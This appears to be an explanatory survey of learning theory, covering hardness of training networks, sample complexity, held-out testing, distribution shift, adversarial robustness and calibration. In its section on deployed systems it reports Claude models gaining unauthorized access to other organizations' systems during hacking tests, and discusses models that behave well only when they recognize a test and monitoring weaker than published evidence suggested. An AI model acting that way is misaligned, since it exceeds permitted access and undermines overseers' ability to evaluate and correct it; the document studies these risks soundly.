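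Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov (2006) used cryptographic assumptions to show that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn. These predictors accept an input if it satisfies all of several linear inequalities, and a two-layer network of threshold units can compute them. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt random bits and so produce labelled examples of the decryption function. A learner that predicts the labels of new ciphertexts therefore breaks the encryption, whatever form its predictor takes. Klivans and Sherstov applied this argument to cryptosystems by Oded Regev. They concluded that a polynomial-time learner for intersections of n^c halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant c > 0, would solve a problem about finding short vectors in lattices that is believed to be intractable.

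The inputs in that proof are ciphertexts, but Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi (2021) showed that learning ReLU networks with two hidden layers is also hard in general on Gaussian inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators turn a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. In the learning problem, the input encodes which seed bits to combine, the label is the resulting output bit, and the network to be learned contains the seed. No learner can predict truly random labels better than by guessing, so an efficient learner that beat guessing here would distinguish the generator's output from a random string, contradicting the assumption.

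### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't determine how much time a problem takes, so many researchers have relied on a stronger conjecture about 3-SAT to bound that time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(cn) in the worst case. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

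In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with algorithms found by their AI models (Fortnow and Gasarch, *Computational Complexity* blog). Both algorithms run in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n) (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, 2026). *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that the strong version of the hypothesis is also false. The algorithms have no practical effect. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. But any lower bound whose proof assumed ETH is no longer supported by that proof.

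A brute-force method trains a two-layer ReLU network on n examples, each with d input values, by trying every way a hyperplane can split the data, which takes time n^O(d). *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) shows that, if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds, no algorithm can train even a single ReLU in time n^o(d). The proof encodes the problem of finding a clique, a set of k mutually connected points in a graph, as a training set with d = 2k.

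The encoding is still valid, and so are two of its consequences. Training is NP-hard, and a training algorithm that runs in time f(d)·n^c, with c independent of d, would give a similarly fast algorithm for finding cliques of size k, contradicting the standard but unproven conjecture FPT ≠ W[1]. But FPT ≠ W[1] does not rule out time n^√d, which for d = 100 input values would mean n^10 instead of n^100. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* describes a possible replacement, Stefan Szeider's conjecture that finding a clique with one point from each row of a k × k grid takes about as long as trying all k^k choices. If true, this conjecture would restore the lost bound for cliques and, through the encoding, the one for ReLUs.

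Goel and colleagues studied how running time depends on the allowed excess error ε when weights and inputs have bounded length. They showed that Gap-ETH rules out a running time of 2^o(1/ε) for two or more ReLUs, even on data that they can fit perfectly. Gap-ETH is the hypothesis that even distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those far from satisfiable takes exponential time. It is false, because a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT also makes this distinction. The lower bound probably weakens only slightly as a result. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is equivalent to ruling out time 2^(n^(1−c)) for 3-SAT for every constant c > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, and it implies a matching gap version. The reduction should then still rule out running times such as 2^((1/ε)^0.99).

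Goel and colleagues ruled out learning a single ReLU on arbitrary data in time 2^o(1/ε²) by assuming that no subexponential algorithm can approximate the densest subgraph of a given size in a graph with few edges per vertex. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the refutation extends to problems with a sufficiently compact translation into 3-SAT. The densest-subgraph problem has such a translation, with one variable per vertex and per edge and a counting circuit of proportional size, so the assumption is also false. The first proof that a learner restricted to returning a ReLU is slower than an unrestricted one relied on this assumption. The unrestricted learner needs only time 2^O(1/ε). A weaker assumption that rules out only time 2^(N^0.99) on N vertices would restore that separation, but it would need a separate justification.

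Other learning results have lost their support in the same way. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) assumed Gap-ETH in its results on linear classifiers that must tolerate small malicious changes to their inputs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes classes that are learnable from O(1/ε) examples in time 2^O(n). It also claims that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can learn these classes from δn examples in time 2^(δn), but that claim assumed a randomized ETH and has lost its support. A weaker claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from O(log n) examples, still stands because it assumes only NP ≠ RP, the randomized counterpart of P ≠ NP.

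The cryptographic results still hold because they assume only that polynomial-time algorithms fail. The new algorithms do recover the seed of a local pseudorandom generator in subexponential time, since each output bit constrains a fixed number of seed bits, but that is still far from polynomial time. The same applies to the assumption in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) that no efficient algorithm can prove most random formulas unsatisfiable. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked OpenAI whether the algorithms break encryption in use, and that the company had checked and was reasonably sure they do not.

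### Targets that depend on a few directions

Since Gaussian inputs alone don't make networks learnable, theorems that prove learnability also restrict the target function. A single-index target has the form y = g(w·x), where x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, w is an unknown direction and g is a function of one variable. The learner has to find only about d numbers, so a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information.

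Gradient descent may need many more examples. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath showed in 2021 that the number depends on the information exponent of g. This is the lowest degree s that appears when g is written as a constant plus a combination of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. A random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with w, and the gradient's component towards w is proportional to the overlap raised to the power s − 1. If s is large, the loss is therefore nearly flat where training starts. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once needs on the order of d examples for s = 1, slightly more for s = 2, and d^(s−1) for s of 3 or more. With d = 1,000 and constants ignored, that is 1,000 examples for s = 1, a million for s = 3 and 10^12 for s = 5.

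A ReLU is NP-hard to fit to arbitrary data, but because it has s = 1, it is among the easiest functions to learn when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are correct.

The exponent s − 1 is specific to the algorithm. In 2023, Alex Damian and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed to about d^(s/2) by smoothing the loss. Transforming the labels can help even more. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, s is 3, but squaring the labels lowers the exponent to 2 because the squared label is correlated with z² − 1. In 2024, Damian and others defined the generative exponent as the lowest exponent achievable by transforming the labels, and proved that it determines how many examples statistical-query learners need. Reusing examples has a similar effect. Jason Lee, Kazusato Oko, Taiji Suzuki and Denny Wu proved that a suitably trained two-layer network that reuses examples can learn any polynomial g from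 about d of them, up to logarithmic factors.

Multi-index targets depend on several directions, and training time depends on whether a learner can find them one at a time. With inputs of ±1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is easy to learn because the first term reveals x₁, after which the second reveals x₂ and the third x₃. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone is a parity, which reveals nothing until the learner has all three coordinates. Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap as the largest number of coordinates that a learner must find at once, which is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product. They conjecture that training time grows like d^max(leap, 2), and prove a version of this for some two-layer networks trained in a modified way.

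This may explain why networks succeed on natural data but fail on parities, since natural tasks may have easier parts that lead to harder ones. The explanation is speculative, because photographs and text are nothing like independent Gaussian numbers, and nobody knows the leap of a practical task.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A fully connected layer that reads a 32 × 32 grid with 64 numbers per position and produces another grid of the same shape has 4.3 billion weights. Restricting each output to a 3 × 3 neighbourhood reduces this to about 38 million, and sharing the filter between positions reduces it to 36,864.

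Fewer weights mean a shorter description and lower capacity, but a wide fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, so a fair comparison has to include the training algorithm. Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora made such a comparison in 2021. If a fully connected network starts from Gaussian weights and trains by gradient descent, rotating all the inputs rotates the first layer's weights and leaves the predictions unchanged on average. The network therefore learns the true target no more easily than any rotated version of it. Li and colleagues found a task with d-dimensional inputs where, because of this, a fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, while a constant number is enough for a convolutional network.

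In 2023, Zihao Wang and Lei Wu separated the savings in examples that come from local filters and from sharing them across positions. On a simple regression task with d input values, fully connected networks need on the order of d² examples, networks with local but unshared filters need about d, and convolutional networks need only about log² d. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072, so ignoring constants, these are 9.4 million, 3,072 and 64 examples. Sharing reduces the number from d to log² d because a network without it has to learn the same pattern separately at every position. The lower bounds apply to standard training. The upper bounds show that this many examples suffice, but not that gradient descent finds the right filters. The task is also artificial, and in real images position matters, since sky is usually at the top.

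### Transformers and long inputs

Language models are transformers, whose central component is the attention head. A head gives each token in its context a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Because it averages, the output doesn't grow with the length of the context. Benjamin Edelman, Surbhi Goel, Sham Kakade and Cyril Zhang (2022) used this to bound the capacity of transformers with limited weight norms. The sample size in their bound grows only with the logarithm of the context length, and that logarithm only doubles between 1,000 tokens and a million. One head is enough to pick out the few tokens on which a sparse function depends.

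The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples but doesn't bound the computation needed to search for the right function. Specifying which three of 1,000 tokens matter takes about 27 bits, but there are about 166 million possible triples. If the label is the parity of the three tokens, a learner using statistical queries learns almost nothing until it tries the right triple.

Intermediate steps can remove this obstacle. In chain-of-thought generation, a model writes a sequence of tokens before its answer, computing each from the ones before it. Nirmit Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, analyze a single next-token rule f applied repeatedly, with the last token taken as the answer. If f comes from a finite class F, each f determines the whole map from prompts to answers, so there are at most |F| such maps for any chain length. By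 the realizable formula, (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε prompts are enough. For a threshold unit with 1,000 weights of 16 bits, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 222,000 prompts, whether the chain has ten steps or 10,000. If each of 10,000 steps had its own weights, the formula would give over 2 billion.

The computation needed for learning depends on whether the training data include the chains. If they do, every token is a labelled example of f, and if f is a threshold unit, linear programming finds weights that fit. Joshi and colleagues proved that learning from the final answers alone is intractable, assuming that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates are hard to learn. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) weakens the assumption to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on a random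 input. It shows that one threshold unit, applied repeatedly, can compute any polynomial-time function with only polynomial overhead, including the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers build from one-way functions.

The same contrast holds for parities. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity of k bits in one gradient step if the training data contain the correct intermediate parities, whereas without them, gradient methods with limited precision need many steps. These results assume that the intermediate steps are correct, but the reasoning text that language models learn from contains errors and omissions, and no single rule in a known class produced it.

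Users also give models longer inputs than those in training. PAC theorems don't cover this distribution shift, but some guarantees can be proved for learners that prefer simple rules. A finite automaton, for example, reads an input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of n states it is in. If two n-state automata disagree on any input, they disagree on one of length at most 2n − 2. So if an n-state automaton produces the labels, a learner that has seen the labels of all inputs up to that length, and picks the smallest automaton that fits them, is right on inputs of every length. Computing the parity of a binary string takes two states, so the labels of the seven strings of length at most 2, including the empty string, are enough to learn it.

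Xinting Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed an idealized learner that picks a transformer with the lowest complexity penalty among those that fit the shorter inputs. They proved that once the training inputs are long enough, this learner is also correct on longer inputs, for a class of functions that includes copying a string without repeated symbols. Parity appears to lie outside this class, and in experiments transformers trained on short parities usually fail on longer ones. In 2025, Zachary Izzo, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee gave the first bounds on the necessary training length. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent behaves like the idealized learner.

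| Architecture or training step | What is proved | Assumption that real systems break |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a small ReLU network exactly | NP-hard, even for one unit | Worst-case data and a fixed small size; real networks are wide |
| Gradient steps on parities of many bits | Exponentially many steps with limited accuracy | No partial solution helps; natural tasks usually have easier parts |
| Gradient descent on a single-index target | About d^(s−1) examples for s of 3 or more, fewer if examples are reused | Gaussian inputs and one relevant direction |
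| Convolution with shared filters | About log² d examples, against d without sharing | A synthetic task in which position doesn't matter |
| Attention over T tokens | Sample size grows with log T | Limited weight norms and a learner that finds the best fit |
| Training on chains of thought | Sample size independent of chain length for a finite class | Correct chains from one rule in a known class |
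| Longer inputs than in training | Correct beyond some training length, for some functions | A learner that always picks the simplest fit |

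## Held-out tests and changing data

The theorems about particular architectures cover idealized tasks or learners, so they can't certify an already trained network. A developer can do that by counting the finished network's mistakes on labelled examples that were not used to train it or to choose between versions of it. This test usually gives a much tighter guarantee than any bound computed from the training data.

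### One fixed model

By the time of the test, the network is a single predictor, and nothing about it depends on the test examples. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly, without a union bound. With n test examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

|test error − population risk| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so the test error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the population risk. The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 10,000 training examples, the union bound on the gap for the earlier network of one million parameters is 3,330 percentage points.

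An exact calculation gives a better interval. The number of mistakes on n independent examples follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any count for each possible error rate. The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes error rates for which a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5 percent. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the interval extends at most 1 percentage point in either direction with 10,000 examples. It is narrower when mistakes are rare. One network in the study labelled 95.9 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the interval for its accuracy runs from 95.5 to 96.3 percent.

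Suppose a system passes all n trials. If its failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−pn). That probability drops below 5 percent once pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3, so with 95 percent confidence the failure rate is at most 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, so a system that handles a million messages a day could still average 300 failures a day. Certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

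A system that meets the standard can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, it needs a failure rate of about one in 58 million. Someone also has to judge every trial. At a minute each, three million judgements take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A program can judge them faster, but if it detects only half of all failures, finding none in n trials limits the failure rate only to 6/n.

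Training-set bounds don't require holding out labels for testing, but the saving is usually too small to matter. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on any of a developer's m labelled examples. Holding out a third of them for testing limits the error rate to 9/m. Training on all of them and applying the Occam bound gives (ln(1/P(h)) + 3)/m, which is lower only if the network's description takes fewer than nine bits. The smallest safety judge of Lamb and colleagues takes 80 bits.

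The better reason to study training-set bounds is to explain why networks do well on new data. We can't tell from a test result whether a network does well because it has a short description, because its training was stable, or for some reason nobody has thought of. We also can't tell how its error would change with twice the data.

### Using a test set more than once

The calculation requires that the test examples had no influence on the model. If a developer finishes 100 models, tests them all on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best, a union bound over the 100 widens the margin only slightly, from 1.4 points to 2.0. The margin widens more if each result influences the next model. Suppose that after every test the developer learns only whether the new model beat the previous best. After 100 such answers, the developer could have arrived at any of 2^100 models, and a union bound over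 them gives a margin of 6 points. If the developer sees the exact score each time, the margin is about 22 points.

These are worst-case figures, and the effect in practice could be much smaller. Researchers had tuned image networks against the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built new versions of both. They drew the new images from the same sources, kept to a similar period for ImageNet and followed the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers took the place of the paid students who had labelled the original. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

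| Model | Test | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in the study | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| Best network on the original test | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since even at 99.99 percent confidence the interval for the new ImageNet test is at most 2 points either way. Either the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images came from a slightly different distribution. Recht and colleagues argue for the second explanation. If the models had adapted, later ones should have lost more accuracy because they had more opportunity to adapt, but they lost less. The order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the old test corresponded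 to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. When the researchers kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models nearly regained their original ImageNet scores. An earlier replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), had found drops of 4 to 10 points for a broad range of deep networks and the same pattern across models.

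The argument is about the trend, so it doesn't exclude a small amount of adaptation common to all the models. But it suggests that reusing a test set did less harm than the worst case allows. The larger problem is that the Wide ResNet's interval, 95.5 to 96.3 percent, applies only to accuracy on images from the distribution behind the original test. People who carefully tried to reproduce that distribution measured an accuracy six points lower.

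### Test questions in the training text

A language model's pretraining text may also have included the test questions and their answers, the same problem that casts doubt on the bounds of Zhu and colleagues. If a model would answer 60 percent of new questions correctly but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, it scores 68 percent, and the binomial interval around that score is no wider than it would be without the memorization.

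The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and other researchers at Scale AI commissioned about 1,200 arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public problems tended to have larger drops. The strongest models showed little difference. This is moderately reassuring about one benchmark, but developers have since replaced those models. Each new model needs its own check with new questions that are as hard as the old ones, and the image experiments showed that equal difficulty is hard to achieve.

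### When the distribution changes

Can a developer bound the error on a new distribution without labels from it? *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on messages from current users and offered to a new one. The old distribution is the source and the new one is the target. For two labels and any predictor h in a class H,

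target risk of h ≤ source risk of h + divergence + λ.

The source risk is the error on the old users' messages, which an ordinary held-out test measures.

The divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It doesn't involve the true labels, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled messages.

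The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single predictor in H achieves, and h* is the predictor that achieves it. The predictor h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the divergence. They disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source risks. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

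Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target. Suppose the new user gets the same kinds of messages as the old users, 30 percent of them newsletters, so the divergence is zero, and the filter makes no mistakes for the old users. If the new user agrees with the old users about what is spam, λ and the target risk are zero too. If the new user disagrees with them about every newsletter but nothing else, any filter misjudges each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so λ is 0.3. The filter is then wrong on 30 percent of the new user's messages. The unlabelled messages are identical in the two cases, so the developer cannot use them to determine which case applies.

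Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case for adapting a model to new data. That is plausible for spam, since people mostly agree on what spam is. But it is still an assumption about the labels, and a developer who makes it is assuming that the data hasn't changed in the way an unlabelled sample can't reveal.

The divergence causes trouble of its own. Estimating it from m′ unlabelled inputs on each side adds a term to the bound,

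4√( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ),

where d is the VC dimension of H. For half-planes, 10,000 inputs from each side and 95 percent confidence, this is 32 percentage points. For a deep network, whose VC dimension can exceed the number of available inputs, it is vacuous. The divergence itself can also reach its maximum of 1. This happens if H contains two predictors that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, and a large network can usually represent such a pair whenever old and new inputs are distinguishable at all. As with uniform convergence, the bound has to cover predictors that training would never produce.

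A few target labels are more useful than this calculation. If the new user labels 1,000 randomly chosen messages, Hoeffding's inequality gives the filter's error rate for that user to within 4.3 percentage points, and it doesn't require the divergence or λ.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Someone trying to get a message past a filter chooses wording that the filter will misclassify. Robust PAC learning models this by giving each input x a set U(x) of all the inputs an adversary may substitute for it. For photographs, U(x) might contain every image that differs from x by a barely visible amount at each pixel. The robust loss on an example is 1 if the predictor mislabels any member of U(x), and the robust risk is the expected robust loss. The definition of learning is the usual one with robust risk in place of population risk, so the realizable case requires some member of H to have zero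 robust risk.

Testing for robust risk is harder than ordinary testing because the tester has to decide, for each example, whether the model makes a mistake anywhere in U(x). A search can confirm a mistake by finding it but can also miss one, so counting successful attacks can make a system look safer than it is.

Learning is harder too. The obvious method is to pick the member of H with the lowest robust error on the training set. Developers approximate this by adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs as well as the originals. In ordinary PAC learning, any member of H that makes no training mistakes will do, given enough examples. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that this fails for robust risk. There are classes of VC dimension 1 that no learner can robustly learn if it must return a member of the class. They also constructed a learner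 that can return predictors outside the class and succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples was exponential in that dimension.

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced this to a linear dependence with bagging, which is much simpler. On each random sub-sample, the learner finds a member of H with the lowest robust error, and these predictors vote. With n examples and VC dimension d, the robust risk of the vote is at most of order

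(d + ln(1/δ))/n,

which is the optimal rate for ordinary learning.

To see how a majority vote can help, suppose every photograph has 100 permitted alterations, and each of 100 predictors fails on a different one. Every predictor has a robust risk of 1, because the adversary can always choose the alteration that fools it. But each alteration fools only one predictor, so the majority vote has a robust risk of 0. The main step of Montasser's proof shows that something similar holds in general. For a typical example, any alteration the adversary picks fools only a small share of the predictors trained on random samples.

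The vote uses on the order of d* predictors, where d* is the dual VC dimension, whereas three are enough for an optimal vote in ordinary learning. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of predictors in H for which suitable inputs produce every possible combination of answers. It equals d for half-spaces, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d is 10. Montasser also proved that for such classes, if a learner can solve fewer than d* of these robust training problems, then in some cases its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

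The theorem settles how the number of examples depends on d, but it doesn't certify any deep network in use. For a network like VGG, d/n is far above 1. The method also requires exactly minimizing the robust training error, which adversarial training isn't guaranteed to do. Finally, somebody has to specify U(x), which is easy for small changes to pixels, but nobody has a precise description of all the ways to rephrase a harmful request.

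### Systems in use

A deployed model also influences its own inputs. Users may reword a request after the model refuses it, and an agent that edits software later reads the files it changed. Messages logged under an old model are therefore not a random sample of the inputs a new model will receive. A developer can release the new model to randomly chosen users and check the results, but each user then counts as only one independent example, so there are far fewer examples than messages. Even users aren't independent if they tell each other which attacks work.

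If a system fails on one random request in a million, someone who sends three million random requests has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as before. Real attackers don't choose their requests at random, so they may need far fewer.

It can even be unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases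 and no others of similar severity.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. A user could not rely on either figure as a failure rate, because the first group consists of unusual tests and most of the second probably offered no opportunity for such an intrusion. The scan may also have missed cases. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the scan detects at least 47 percent of such incidents.

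Developers have no past catastrophes to count, so they argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and an assessment of the models' behaviour. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of these claims and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

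How strong the four lines of evidence are together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each had a 30 percent chance of missing the problem. If they were independent, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but if they always failed together, all four would miss it 30 percent of the time. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could make several of them fail at once, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

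Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

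An argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model, so its conclusion doesn't carry over to the next one. METR had access to extensive non-public data for a separate part of the report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

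## Calibrated confidence

A held-out test gives one error rate for all inputs, but a user reading a particular answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be right. Most classifiers produce a number that looks like this probability. The softmax function turns the network's scores for the labels into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest is the network's confidence in its answer. The architecture does not ensure that answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right at every level of confidence.

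### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct label and P̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means that for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p ) = p.

This definition covers only the model's top answer. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that a patient whose most likely diagnosis is a benign tumour also cares whether a predicted 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer is accurate. A stronger definition therefore applies the same condition to the probability of every label.

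A calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose half of all messages are harmful, and a filter assigns a probability of 0.5 to every message. The filter is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. A better filter assigns 0.9 to half of the messages and 0.1 to the rest, and both probabilities match the actual frequencies of harmful messages. This filter is sharper, meaning that its predictions vary more with the input. An overconfident filter might separate the messages the same way but assign 1 and 0. Its accuracy is also 90 percent, but each of its probabilities is off by 0.1.

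A proper scoring rule takes both calibration and sharpness into account. It is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

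which is lowest at q = p. The filter that always states 0.5 scores 0.25, the sharp calibrated filter 0.09 and the overconfident one 0.10. The log loss is also a proper scoring rule.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort n answers into bins by confidence, with n_b answers in bin b, and take

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |.

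Suppose a model gives 600 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 80 percent are right, and 400 with confidence 0.6, of which 65 percent are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The result depends on the bins. If all 1,000 answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE is only 0.04, because overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can make the measured error too low but never too high. For a network recalibrated on ImageNet, the measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

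With limited data, narrow bins instead make the measured ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidence close to 0.8. If they are split into 100 bins of ten, each bin's accuracy differs from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average by chance, so the measured ECE is about 0.10 although the true error is zero. With ten bins of 100 answers, it is about 0.03. This upward bias also depends on the model's accuracy. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that in one family of image networks, the more accurate ones looked either better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of answers.

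### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian approximations

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that image networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for a small network of 1990s design. They argue that this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further just by becoming more confident. In one run, the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the log loss on test images rose.

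Their remedy, temperature scaling, has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. On held-out labelled examples, divide all the network's scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on these examples.
4. Use the same T for every later input.

For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the scores by T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so the accuracy stays the same. On the 110-layer network, it reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. A more flexible version with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.5 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective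 correction for a trained network.

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If one network gives "cat" 0.99 and another gives "dog" 0.99, the average is about 0.5 for each, so the ensemble is less confident on inputs where its networks disagree. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage.

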